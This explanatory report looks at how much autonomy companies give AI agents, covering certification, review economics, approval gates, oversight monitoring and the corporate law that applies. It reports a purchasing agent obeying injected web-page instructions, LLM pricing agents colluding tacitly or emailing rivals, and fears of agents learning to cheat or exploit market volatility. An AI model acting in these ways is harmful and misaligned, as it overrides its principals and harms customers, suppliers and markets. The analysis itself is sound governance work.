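Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body should certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The body could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit organisation such as METR, or a company. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument with evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. Feng and colleagues model this on the safety case, an argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The body would then run its own private tests and either issue the certificate or ask for changes.

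A certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and operating environment. Changing any of these could alter how the agent deals with its user, so the developer would have to renew the certificate, although a minor update might get a quicker review. This fixes a weakness of permissions that name only the model, which stay valid even when the prompts, tools or environment change. The renewal requirement also creates work for the wholesaler or its software vendor, because connecting a certified agent to a payments account changes both its tools and its environment.

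Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level with an "assisted evaluation". The tester first gives the agent a set of tasks with no human help. If its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, it is a level 5 agent. If not, the tester repeats the tasks with the kind of help a level 4 user would give, then a level 3 user, and so on until the agent reaches the threshold.

This procedure does not distinguish between acting alone and succeeding alone. The runaway pricing rule for the wholesaler's valve would fail the first round because it sets absurd prices, so the test would assign it a lower level. Yet the rule runs without ever requesting human input, which is what a buyer most needs to know. A better test would record what the agent does when it ought to stop and no user answers.

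A certificate's value also depends on how people use the agent. Feng and colleagues point out that if a level 4 agent can make money after one simple approval, it poses similar risks to a level 5 agent that does so without approval. A certifier could confirm that the agent asks for approval, but not that the wholesaler's clerk reads the request before approving it.

### How many decisions to review

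In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) describe a purchasing agent that may place orders of up to 50,000 rupees. A supplier's web page contains hidden instructions to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows them and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. They write that a clerk who misread the page would have made one bad order.

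Their formula weighs the cost of reviewing an agent's actions against harm that spreads in this way:

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa).

T is the expected cost per action. The agent takes a share *a* of its actions without review, each review costs *c*, and *h* is the expected harm of an unreviewed action before errors spread. The number β measures how far errors spread through other unreviewed actions. If β is 0, the average harm of an unreviewed action is *h*, however many others go unreviewed. If β is 1.5 and nobody reviews anything, the average harm rises to 2.5*h*.

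Leaving slightly more unreviewed saves *c* and adds h + 2βha in harm, per unit of *a*. The cost is lowest where these are equal, at

a = (c − h)/(2βh),

provided that this lies between 0 and 1. The table uses β = 1.5 and a review cost of $1, so reviewing everything always costs $1.00 per action.

| h/c | Best share left unreviewed | Cost at the best share | Cost with no review |
|---|---|---|---|
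| 0.25 | 1.00 | $0.63 | $0.63 |
| 0.3 | 0.78 | $0.73 | $0.75 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | $0.85 | $1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | $0.99 | $2.00 |
| 1 | 0 | $1.00 | $2.50 |

Darapaneni and colleagues offer the formula as a concept and say that nobody has estimated its parameters. Their claim that full autonomy isn't worthwhile when errors spread is too strong, because under their formula it is worthwhile whenever *h* is no more than c/(1 + 2β), which is a quarter of the review cost in this table. The exact optimum hardly matters when *h* is high relative to c. When h/c is 0.8, choosing the best share instead of reviewing everything saves less than one cent per action.

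The share of invoices the wholesaler should review depends heavily on β. The earlier calculation assumed that errors don't spread. Unreviewed invoices lost an average of 80 cents each and a proper check cost $1, so the company did best without a reviewer. With *h* = 0.80 and β = 1.5, the formula gives a review rate of 92%. But the 80 cents came from a system working without any review, so it already includes any spreading. In that case *h*(1 + β) is 0.80, *h* is 0.32, and the company should review 29%. To find out which of these rates is right, the wholesaler would have to run the system at two different rates of review and compare the average loss on unreviewed invoices.

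The formula also assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only a fraction *q* of errors and the ones they miss don't spread, the best share becomes (c − qh)/(2βh). When h/c is 0.8 and reviewers catch half the errors, the best share rises from 0.08 to 0.25 because review is worth less.

Treating all actions as equally harmful is a bigger mistake. Suppose a system handles 990 routine invoices with an expected harm of 80 cents each, and ten changes to suppliers' bank details with an expected harm of $100 each. The average harm is $1.79, so under the formula everything should be reviewed even if errors don't spread. Reviewing everything costs $1,070, at $1 per invoice and $8 per change of bank details. Reviewing only the bank details costs $80 and leaves $792 of expected harm on the invoices, for a total of $872. Darapaneni and colleagues accept this point and recommend a separate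 level of autonomy for each class of action. The law fixes some classes at *a* = 0, and the number of available reviewers limits the rest.

The formula also leaves out the timing of reviews. It counts only the share of actions reviewed, so a daily check counts the same as a monthly one. In the purchasing example, a daily check would probably have stopped the agent after one or two orders, even if nobody had approved any in advance.

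Their budgeting advice also conflicts with the formula. They take a result from information security research, that spending on protection should never exceed about 37% of the expected loss, and apply it to reviews and other controls on agents. At h/c = 0.8, however, following the formula means spending 92 cents on review to avoid $2.00 of harm, which is 46%. The security result holds only under particular assumptions about how spending reduces risk, and the formula can't satisfy them.

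### Granting autonomy on a track record

A company could start by requiring frequent approvals and remove them as the system proves reliable. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) argues that companies are likely to judge reliability by the wrong record, that of the finished work. If a reviewer has corrected the system's errors, the finished work makes the system look more reliable than it is, an effect Azevedo calls masking.

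Suppose the wholesaler's system handles 98% of invoices correctly and the clerk catches 60% of its errors. The accounts are then 99.2% accurate. If the owners conclude from this that they no longer need her checks, the error rate rises from 0.8% to 2%. In Azevedo's simulations, judging agents by corrected results gave them 36% too much authority. The remedy is to log each decision before and after correction and to grant authority based on the uncorrected record.

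Azevedo also derives the smallest share of work that someone must review to reach a quality target:

(target − uncorrected accuracy) / (uncorrected error rate × share of errors caught).

For a target of 99%, the wholesaler's clerk would have to review 0.01/(0.02 × 0.6), or 83% of invoices. For a target of 99.5%, the clerk would have to review 125%, which is impossible. In such a case, Azevedo advises against delegating the task until the company has a better system, a better reviewer or an easier version of the task.

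Another of the paper's formulas is less convincing. It allocates delegated work in proportion to s√(s(1 − s)), where *s* is the system's uncorrected accuracy on a type of task. The formula gives the most weight to tasks the system gets right 75% of the time. Before any separate cap on authority, these get more than three times as much weight as tasks it gets right 99% of the time. Azevedo explains that review rarely finds errors in very strong work. This is a poor reason to delegate less of that work, though it is a good reason to send reviewers elsewhere.

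The paper's evidence comes from simulations built on its own assumptions and from a reconstructed software project with 2,400 items. Azevedo says the paper does not study a working business or compare the method with strong alternatives. The argument for separate records needs little evidence, though, because it follows from arithmetic.

Permission based on a record should also expire. Azevedo estimates how long a system can run without intervention by dividing its margin above the quality target by the rate at which its quality declines. If the wholesaler's system were 0.4 percentage points above its target and lost 0.1 points a month as suppliers changed their invoices, the permission would need renewing within four months. A new model would need a new record as well as a new certificate.

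Frequent decisions suit this approach best. The wholesaler could run the system in shadow mode, where it records what it would have paid while the clerk does the job, and collect 10,000 comparisons in a month. Changes to bank details are much rarer, at 30 a month. To be 95% confident that the system wrongly accepts fewer than one in 500, the company would need about 1,500 changes without a mistake, which would take more than four years. Collecting enough evidence isn't practical for decisions this rare, so the company should keep requiring approval for them.

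*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev and colleagues (2026), covers reputation systems for agents and rules for delegating to other agents, including how to narrow permissions with each delegation. Azevedo calls it comprehensive but notes that it offers no formal bounds, so a company can't use it to determine how good an agent's reputation has to be.

### Taking control back after errors

Azevedo's measure is an average, so it can hide a cluster of errors. Suppose two systems each make ten errors in 1,000 invoices. One makes them over a month, while the other makes all ten in two hours after misreading a supplier's new invoice format. The measure is the same for both, but someone should have stopped the second system.

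*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) studies errors that arrive in clusters. An agent that has made a false claim may use it as a premise for its next step, so one error makes another more likely. The paper models this with a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. Suppose the wholesaler's system has a baseline rate of 0.2 errors a day, and each error adds 0.4 to the rate, an increase that halves every day. A single error raises the rate to 0.6, which falls to 0.4 after one day and 0.3 after two. If a second error occurs one day after the first, the rate rises from 0.4 to 0.8. A simple rule might hand control to the clerk when the rate exceeds 0.5 and return it to the system when the rate falls to 0.3.

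Some evidence suggests that errors cluster. Yan and colleagues analysed 163 recorded sessions of coding agents and 950 runs of a benchmark in which agents perform tasks with conflicting goals. In both datasets, a model that used earlier errors predicted later ones better than a model that didn't. They describe the analysis as exploratory and their labels for the coding errors as provisional. Neither dataset involves payments or prices.

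They then trained a controller in a simulation to decide when a person should take over, how carefully she should check, and when to hand control back. It scored better than keeping either the AI or a person in charge throughout. When the simulation began with the AI in control, the person was in charge 46.4% of the time. This fell to 0.9% when errors spread half as strongly and rose to 73.6% when they spread one and a half times as strongly. The cost of the person's time mattered about as much. Raising it from 0.75 to 1.25 times the baseline cut her time in charge from 76.0% to 13.7%.

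These large swings make the results hard to apply, because a company that misjudged how errors spread would choose a completely different arrangement. The simulation also assumes that the supervisor sees each error when it happens. But the wholesaler might not learn of a false payment until the real supplier complains a month later, and by then the cluster would be over. The rule would work better with warning signs that appear immediately, such as rejected payments, duplicate invoice numbers or an unusual run of new bank accounts.

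Azevedo's uncorrected record is more useful for deciding how much autonomy to grant the system over months, and Yan and colleagues' rule is more useful for deciding when to suspend that autonomy today. Using them together creates a problem that neither paper resolves. In Yan and colleagues' model, checking prevents errors from spreading, and the controller restores autonomy after a period with few problems under human control. A manager can't easily tell whether the system has recovered or the clerk is preventing problems, which is masking again. The wholesaler could log the system's proposals while the clerk is in charge and restore its autonomy only when the proposals themselves are sound.

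### Limits, delays and gates

Darapaneni and colleagues argue that a company can't use pay to align an AI agent, as it might with a manager, so it must monitor the agent or restrict what it can do. A restriction is most useful when it doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. Feng and colleagues note that an agent may not reliably recognise which of its actions are important enough to need approval. The wholesaler's payment software can instead require approval based on facts it can check itself, such as a new bank account, a missing purchase order or a running total above the cap.

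Companies can also make some decisions more reversible. A bank transfer is hard to recover once sent, but the wholesaler could hold all payments until five o'clock and cancel any of them before then. Few suppliers would notice, and the delay would give the company time to detect and stop a problem. OpenAI reported that in one incident, software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but another two and a half hours passed before the run was stopped. In that time, a system paying the wholesaler's 10,000 monthly invoices during office hours would send about 150 payments, worth roughly $150,000.

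The wholesaler might delay large price changes differently, by trying each one at a single depot for two weeks before applying it everywhere, so that a mistake would drive away fewer customers.

Limits have to cover any agents that the system instructs. Darapaneni and colleagues calculate that if each handover in a chain loses 3% of what the company intended, five handovers lose about 14% and ten lose about 26%. The 3% is an assumption, but their rule that no agent should pass on more authority than it received is sensible whatever the true figure. If the wholesaler's purchasing agent may spend $2,000, an agent that it asks to find a valve should not be able to spend $5,000.

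### Decisions that people keep

Some decisions are so serious or hard to reverse that a company may want people to make them, however good the system's record is. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, propose that AI developers disclose a list of these non-delegable decisions. The paper is about AI agents that do research inside the companies that build them. Its examples include approving a large training run, deploying a model, shutting down agents and weakening the oversight of agents.

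An ordinary business can borrow the idea. The wholesaler's list might include closing a depot, dismissing an employee, and ending a contract with a major supplier. It should also include any change to the system's own spending limit, permissions or logs, because a spending limit doesn't constrain a system that can raise it.

Listing the decisions reserved for people doesn't ensure that people make them, so Pistillo and colleagues suggest that companies also disclose every case in which an agent made one of these decisions itself. They also suggest disclosing the results of a test in which the company mixes deliberately flawed proposals in with real ones and counts how many its staff reject. American airport security already does something similar by projecting images of fake weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results only the tester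 knows.

At the wholesaler, a manager could plant 20 false requests to change a supplier's bank details over a few months, after making sure the payment software would block them. If the clerk rejected 14, her measured detection rate would be 70%, but with only 20 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. Pistillo and colleagues add that such tests probably overstate detection, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

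The share of planted errors a clerk catches is also an incomplete measure, because she would score 100% by rejecting every request. The company also has to count how many sound proposals she rejects. The planted errors must resemble those the system really makes, because catching a misspelt company name doesn't show that she would catch a false but convincing letter about a merger.

### How much autonomy agents have in practice

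The most detailed figures on how autonomously AI agents work in practice come from AI developers, which are among the heaviest users of their own agents. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from the companies' voluntary reports that human safety reviewers see less than 0.01% of what internal agents do. At Anthropic, monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week on the most-used internal platform, and people review about 50 of them. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have tested its reviewers thoroughly. Anthropic reported that it did not run extensive evaluations of its human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work.

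Anthropic also reports that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, so staff evidently direct much of the agents' work, although few of them examine it specifically for misconduct. The waiting also creates pressure to remove approvals, much as Gwern predicted.

There is little evidence about other large companies. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for statements acknowledging any of 24 AI risks. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none, as did an estimated 62% of the 1,000 largest. One of the 24 risks, "loss of human agency", includes handing key decisions to AI systems. Only four of the 100 largest companies acknowledged this risk, as did an estimated 0.4% of the 1,000 largest.

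The study measures only what companies say in public. A company may control its agents carefully without writing about it in an annual report, and few finance directors would describe an approval limit as a protection against "loss of human agency". Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported taking some action against AI risks, but they rarely gave enough detail for Saeri and colleagues to tell which risk an action addressed. An investor or regulator could not learn from these documents what a typical large company lets its agents do without approval.

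### When advice settles the matter

These problems can remain even at level 1, where the system only advises. People keep the formal authority to decide, but real authority can still pass to the system.

Suppose the wholesaler's buyer asks a read-only model for a new supplier of copper pipe. It reads forty catalogues and shows her three, with a paragraph on each. She can choose among the three, but the model has already rejected the other thirty-seven, and she won't know whether it was right unless she reads those catalogues herself. A payment cap or an approval gate doesn't address this, because the model never pays anyone.

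Training also affects which options a model offers. Anthropic suspected that training its models to be helpful had made its shop agent too lenient with customers. If a model with the same tendency advised a credit manager about a builder who hasn't paid his bills, it might suggest three repayment plans and never mention stopping his deliveries. The manager would pick one and feel he had made the decision. He could change the instructions if he noticed the missing option, but he would find that hard to do.

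A high rate of agreement between a manager and her system doesn't show which of them is deciding, since a good adviser and a good judge will often agree. To find out, the wholesaler could show its buyer the system's recommendations for a random 100 of 200 purchasing decisions, and record but withhold them for the other 100. If she chose the recommended supplier 90 times with the advice and 55 times without it, the advice would have changed about a third of the decisions where she saw it. The company could then judge from the resulting prices and deliveries whether the advice had improved her decisions.

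If the system's advice turns out to settle most decisions, the company should supervise it much like an agent that acts, by logging its recommendations, checking a sample of the options it rejected and occasionally inserting a bad recommendation. These checks don't work for closing a depot, which happens too rarely for any experiment. For that decision, the owners could ask someone to prepare the case without using the system, and read that case before they see the system's recommendation.

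## When does a company's best choice harm others?

A company that weighs the cost of review against the cost of errors normally counts only the errors it pays for. If the wholesaler's system wrongly withholds a payment, the wholesaler keeps the money for another month, while a small supplier may struggle to pay its staff. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Externalities are the usual reason regulators set stricter limits than a careful company would choose.

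The formula from Darapaneni and colleagues, which balances the cost of reviewing an agent's actions against the harm from unreviewed ones, can illustrate the gap. Suppose again that a review costs $1 and that β, the measure of how far errors spread, is 1.5. If an unreviewed action does 40 cents of expected harm to the wholesaler before errors spread, the wholesaler does best to leave half of the agent's actions unreviewed. If the same action also does 30 cents of harm to suppliers and customers, the ratio of harm to review cost rises from 0.4 to 0.7, and the unreviewed share that is best for everyone together falls to (1 − 0.7)/(2 × 1.5 × 0.7), or about 0.14.

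| Share left unreviewed | Cost to the wholesaler, per action | Harm to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (best for the wholesaler) | $0.85 | $0.26 | $1.11 |
| 0.14 (best for everyone together) | $0.93 | $0.05 | $0.98 |
| 0 | $1.00 | $0 | $1.00 |

Over 10,000 actions, moving from the first row to the second costs the wholesaler about $765 and saves other people about $2,105. Even competent, well-informed owners may have no financial reason to make the change.

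### Prices that rise without an agreement

The formula works for mistakes, which hurt the company as well as outsiders. It can't describe prices that are too high, because the customers' loss is the company's profit. An approval gate does little to prevent such prices, since a sales manager will probably approve a profitable increase.

In tacit collusion, rivals keep prices high without agreeing to, because each expects the others to respond to a price cut. Suppose two wholesalers each earn $300 a week from a valve at a high price, and would each earn $200 if they competed. If one undercuts the other, it earns $400 a week until its rival responds. If the rival responds after a week and prices then stay low, the first wholesaler gains $100 in that week and loses $100 every week afterwards. Software that responds within an hour removes even the first week's gain.

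In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues tested whether simple programs would learn this on their own. Two simulated sellers used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a running estimate of how profitable each price is in each situation, usually picks the price with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries another. The programs received only the prices that both had charged in the previous period. They could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate.

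In the main version of the market, competition would have led to a price of about 1.47, and a monopolist selling both products would have charged about 1.93, or 31% more. The programs earned between 70% and 90% of the extra profit available to a monopolist. If both charged the same price, that price was 15% to 22% above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then raised their prices back up over several periods. Adding sellers reduced the programs' share of the extra profit to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

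Sceptics can point out that the programs needed about 850,000 periods to learn this, more than 2,000 years of daily price changes. A company could train its program in a simulation first, but its real rivals might not behave like the simulated ones. The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which Assad, Clark and colleagues studied in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both adopted pricing software. The 2020 version of the paper put that rise at 28%. The researchers had to infer which stations had adopted the software from sudden changes in how the stations set prices, so the finding is less secure than one based on purchase records.

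Language models can push prices above the competitive level without the long training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put GPT-4 in a market like Calvano's and gave it a record of past prices and its own earlier notes. Prices rose above the competitive level within 300 periods. They rose further when the instructions told the model not to undermine profitability than when the instructions said that a lower price usually sells more. Neither version mentioned collusion. The wholesaler could therefore encourage collusion with an ordinary instruction such as "protect our margins".

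Later work has found other forms of coordination. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models ran firms and chose how much of each of several products to supply. Firms with a lasting memory divided the market by specialising in different products, without exchanging messages. *Institutional AI* also describes research from 2026 in which online platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping assistants in ways that harmed customers. The much newer models that fixed prices in the vending simulations could write to one another, so their cartels are weak evidence of how they would behave if they couldn't communicate.

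A limit on general capability would not solve this problem, because the Q-learning programs had almost none. Even a fixed rule can weaken competition. If the wholesaler's software matches every price cut within minutes, rivals gain little by cutting their prices.

Existing competition law deals with part of the problem by banning agreements to fix prices, and a model that emails a proposed minimum price to a rival leaves evidence of one. But in most countries, firms do not break the law if they separately keep prices high because each expects the other to respond to a price cut. British financial regulators disagree somewhat about how much existing rules can cover. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that Nikhil Rathi, head of the Financial Conduct Authority, told MPs in October that his priority was to make full use of current powers, including competition powers, before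 seeking new ones. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, had said in June that regulators must keep asking whether rules written without any particular technology in mind are still sufficient.

### Many firms, one model

Companies can also harm others by making the same choice, even when the choice is good for each of them. Suppose 100 wholesalers each use a system that has a 1% chance every month of failing and stopping deliveries. Builders whose usual wholesaler fails can buy from another, unless that one has failed too. So assume the harm to builders is $1,000 times the square of the number of failures in a month.

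| Systems in use | Expected failures a month | Expected harm to builders |
|---|---|---|
| 100 unrelated systems, each with a 1% risk | 1.0 | $1,990 |
| One system shared by all, with a 1% risk | 1.0 | $100,000 |
| Two unrelated systems, 50 firms each, with risks of 1% and 1.2% | 1.1 | $55,600 |

A wholesaler sees the same 1% risk in the first two rows, so it can't detect the difference between them from its own records and tests. Builders would be much better off if half the wholesalers used the slightly worse system, but each wholesaler has a reason to pick the better one.

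Buying from different developers may help less than the third row suggests. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. So when rival companies use more capable models, those models make fewer mistakes but are more likely to make the same ones. The study used test questions, and nobody has shown that agents paying invoices share mistakes as often.

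Regulators worry about this most in financial markets. In 2026 Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said of automated trading that agents may pick up cheating and lying as they learn, or stray from the behaviour expected of them, according to TechRadar's *Keeping control as AI agents gain autonomy*, an article by an executive at the software company Basware. In 2025, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, had described how such cheating might arise. News Sniffer's *Bank of England says AI software could create market crisis for profit* reports that the committee feared models might learn that extreme volatility benefited the firms they served, and then exploit other traders' weaknesses in ways that triggered it.

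A crisis could happen without anyone cheating. Suppose ten funds use the same model, and it recommends selling a bond after a 5% fall. One fund's sales would hardly move the price, but ten funds selling at once might push it down another 5% and set off the next group of sellers. The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* reports that Breeden made this argument in her June speech. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes a similar concern about deposits. If customers' agents all move savings in response to the same news, a bank has less time to raise the cash, even though every agent has done what its owner wanted.

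In July, Bailey (2026) said in *Financial Stability Report Press Conference* that the latest models find and exploit software flaws faster, and that firms rushing to patch their systems increase the risk of disruption. Firms that use the same software share this weakness and will tend to rush at the same time. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank also pointed to recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services as a reason not to depend on a single provider.

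Requiring human approval at each firm is a poor defence against a market-wide sell-off, because the approvers see the same falling price and may also decide to sell. Breeden said that relying on a person for every agent action is unlikely to be realistic, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. The Bank and its partners are considering circuit breakers that would limit or stop trading across a whole market. No firm could install these by itself. The Bank is also running simulated markets with AI portfolio managers to find out which of their design features lead to herding.

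So far, adoption has been slow enough to leave time for this work. The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published a survey in October 2026 that 105 firms answered in full. Of those firms, 80% used agents to support decisions under human control, 46% had agents that acted within set restrictions, and only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. The committee judges that agents still play a limited part in the most important financial functions.

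The number of firms is an imperfect measure of the danger, because a few large traders can move a market and two petrol stations are enough for tacit collusion. The survey also covers only the firms that took part. Still, it weakens the case for emergency restrictions and supports the committee's more modest request that safeguards increase as firms give their agents more authority.

### Keeping up with less careful rivals

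A company might accept the extra cost of protecting outsiders and then find that its rivals don't. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that the same kind of competitive pressure will push firms to hand authority to AI, because those that keep people involved in decisions will be slower and more expensive, and will lose business. Today, companies and governments have to take some account of what people want because they depend on people to work, pay taxes and buy things. As AI takes over more of those roles, people lose that leverage, and AI-run firms may use their wealth to influence the laws that could have restrained them.

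Kulveit and colleagues argue that incremental AI progress could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, even without a hostile AI or a sudden breakthrough. They call for better measurement, regulation and international coordination, since no company or country could stop the process alone.

How much pressure a firm feels depends on the decision. In the earlier example, the careful wholesaler spends $765 more a month than its rivals on 10,000 invoices worth about $10 million. That is less than 0.01% of the invoices' value, and no builder will change wholesaler over it. Small savings on hundreds of different decisions could add up, though. The pressure is far stronger in fast trading, as in Gwern's example.

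Competition also passes savings on to customers. If every wholesaler stops making a useless check and prices fall, customers gain, even though the owners may feel they had no choice. Competitive pressure does harm when delegating is cheaper only because somebody else bears part of the cost. A rule that applies to every firm then helps the careful ones by removing their rivals' advantage.

The later steps of the argument are harder to assess because they concern whole societies over decades and rest on reasoning about incentives, not measurements. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies their shared assumption that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people steadily lose power. This is open to doubt because institutions that were failing people might also fail to fund and organise the development of better AI. Voters and shareholders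 also keep their formal authority in the meantime, though Kulveit and colleagues would probably answer that formal authority gives people little control once real authority has moved elsewhere.

### Making the company pay

Liability could close the gap without any limit on AI. If the wholesaler had to compensate suppliers and customers for the full 30 cents of harm, it would count all 70 cents and choose to leave 14% of its actions unreviewed, and no regulator would need to know the figure. If victims recovered only half their losses, the wholesaler would count 55 cents and leave 27% unreviewed.

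Victims often recover less than they should. A supplier may not sue over a payment that arrives a month late, and a builder who pays 15% too much for a valve may never find out. When hundreds of agents sell at the same time, nobody can say which firm's sale caused a particular pensioner's loss. A company also can't lose more than it owns, so a small firm has little financial reason to prevent a disaster that would cost far more than that. The law is also unsettled. Business Quarter reports that the Financial Policy Committee found open questions about who is accountable and who should pay when an agent's transaction goes wrong.

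Compulsory insurance would help with the small firm. An insurer that would have to pay for the disaster has a reason to inspect the controls, and it could charge more to cover a system that pays new bank accounts without verifying them. But insurance works badly when many firms can fail at once. If the 100 wholesalers each insured against a $100,000 loss and used unrelated systems, their insurer would expect about one claim a month. If they all used the same system, it would usually receive none, until one month all 100 claimed together and it owed $10 million. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several large insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies.

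### What a stricter limit costs

Holding back a useful system also harms people outside the company, who pay higher prices or wait longer for a service. LBC's *Overvaluing AI stocks may cause ‘bubble’ to burst* reports that Bailey, despite his warnings, calls himself an optimist about AI because it could raise productivity.

In the wholesaler's example, an excessively strict rule would be cheap, because reviewing every action costs only two cents more than the best arrangement. The rule would not be cheap if it covered the whole economy. Suppose only a tenth of all actions resemble the wholesaler's. The rest do 25 cents of harm to the company before errors spread and none to anyone else, so companies rightly leave them all unreviewed.

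| Rule | Average total cost per action |
|---|---|
| Companies choose for themselves | $0.67 |
| Review limits only for actions that harm others | $0.66 |
| Review of every action | $1.00 |

With these numbers, a targeted rule gains about one cent per action and a blanket rule loses 33 cents. A rule would be worth more if the harm to outsiders were much larger, as it could be in a market crash, but a regulator would still need to know which actions cause that harm. For a fund that sells quickly, the regulator would need to know how many others use the same model, which the fund itself may be unable to find out.

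## What does existing law require of companies that delegate decisions to AI?

Companies owe legal duties to shareholders, customers, employees and markets, and they generally still owe them when software makes the decision. Few of these duties depend on how capable the software is. Company law requires human directors, and courts can hold a company to the information its systems give people. Most rules written for AI apply to particular uses, such as hiring, regardless of which model is used.

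### Who can be a director

Most of the largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware, according to *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a practice note for lawyers. Section 141 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* puts a board of directors in charge of every corporation and requires each director to be a "natural person", meaning a human being rather than a company or other legal entity. The statute does not explain why, but a court can order a human director, unlike software, to pay damages or testify under oath.

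British law reaches the same result less directly. The Companies Act 2006 requires at least one director to be a natural person, so another company can fill a second seat. In 2015 Parliament passed a stricter rule that every director must be human, but governments did not bring it into force for at least ten years. Even without that rule, an AI system can't be a director, because the law does not recognise it as a person of any kind.

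The section of Delaware's corporate law on officers, such as a chief executive or treasurer, doesn't explicitly require them to be "natural" persons, meaning humans. But its wording implies that an officer is a person who can sign documents and resign in writing. A company can call its software "chief purchasing officer", but the title doesn't give the software legal duties.

### What a board may delegate

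Directors may delegate work to others. Delaware requires only that the business be managed "by or under the direction of" the board, and in *Rosenblatt v. Getty Oil* (1985) the state's Supreme Court treated an informed decision to delegate a task as an ordinary exercise of business judgement. The wholesaler's directors could therefore let a system pay invoices and set prices, just as they could leave those tasks to a clerk and a sales manager.

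The board's own powers are harder to delegate. A Delaware board can give most of them to a committee, but only directors can be members, so an AI system can't serve on one. The statute comes closest to allowing an automatic board decision in its rule on written consents. If every director agrees, a consent can take effect when a later event occurs, such as a depot's monthly sales falling below $200,000. The wording doesn't obviously rule out an AI forecast as the event. However, the consent must take effect within 60 days of the instruction to delay it, and a director can withdraw her consent before then.

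The law is less clear on whether directors may rely on an AI's advice. Section 141 fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on information from its officers, employees and board committees. It also covers outside experts, if the company chose them with reasonable care and the director reasonably believes the matter is within their competence. These advisers are all persons, so a director who asks a language model whether to buy a rival, and follows the answer, probably can't claim the protection for expert advice. She has a better claim if the finance director uses the model, checks its work and presents a report, because she is relying on an officer. A lawyer might argue that the model's output is one of the company's records, but that reading is untested.

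Even directors who rely on human advice are less protected than the words "fully protected" suggest. After a Delaware ruling on the sale of the ambulance company Rural/Metro, *Reliance by Directors* (Atkins, 2014) argued that the section, as courts applied it, did not sufficiently protect conscientious directors. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting and a 20-minute oral presentation. A board that approved a merger from a two-page AI summary would be in a similar position.

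Directors rarely pay damages for such mistakes. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* describes the business judgement rule as deference to directors who act loyally and carefully. Under this rule, courts don't second-guess an informed decision merely because it turned out badly. Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* explains that courts always review directors by a more forgiving standard than the standard of conduct the law sets for them. After *Van Gorkom*, Delaware also let companies shield directors from damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. A Delaware court would therefore be unlikely to hold the wholesaler's directors liable merely for choosing a poor pricing system.

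### The duty to monitor

Directors face greater legal risk if they delegate decisions and then fail to monitor them. In *Caremark* (1996), a case about illegal payments at a health-care company, a Delaware judge held that directors must try in good faith to make sure information about legal compliance reaches them. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the principle in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors breach this duty if they make no effort to set up a system of reporting and control, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it, for example by disregarding warnings. Either failure counts as disloyalty, so the protection against damages for carelessness doesn't cover it.

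Shareholder claims that directors failed to oversee their company usually fail, since the shareholder must show bad faith. But the Delaware Supreme Court let one go ahead in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), after a listeria outbreak in Blue Bell ice cream killed three people. The company made only ice cream, yet its board had no committee or regular procedure for food safety, and managers had received warnings that never reached the board. In 2023 a lower court extended the duty of oversight to officers, who must report problems in their own areas.

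The board's duty to monitor mainly concerns lawbreaking, not financial losses. A Delaware judge dismissed most of a 2009 case against Citigroup's directors over mortgage losses, because failing to foresee a business risk was not bad faith. If an AI pricing agent priced valves too low for a year, a claim against the board for failure to monitor would probably fail. A shareholder would have a much stronger case if the agent emailed rivals to propose minimum prices, as models did in Andon Labs' simulations, and the board had never arranged to hear about the agent's dealings with competitors.

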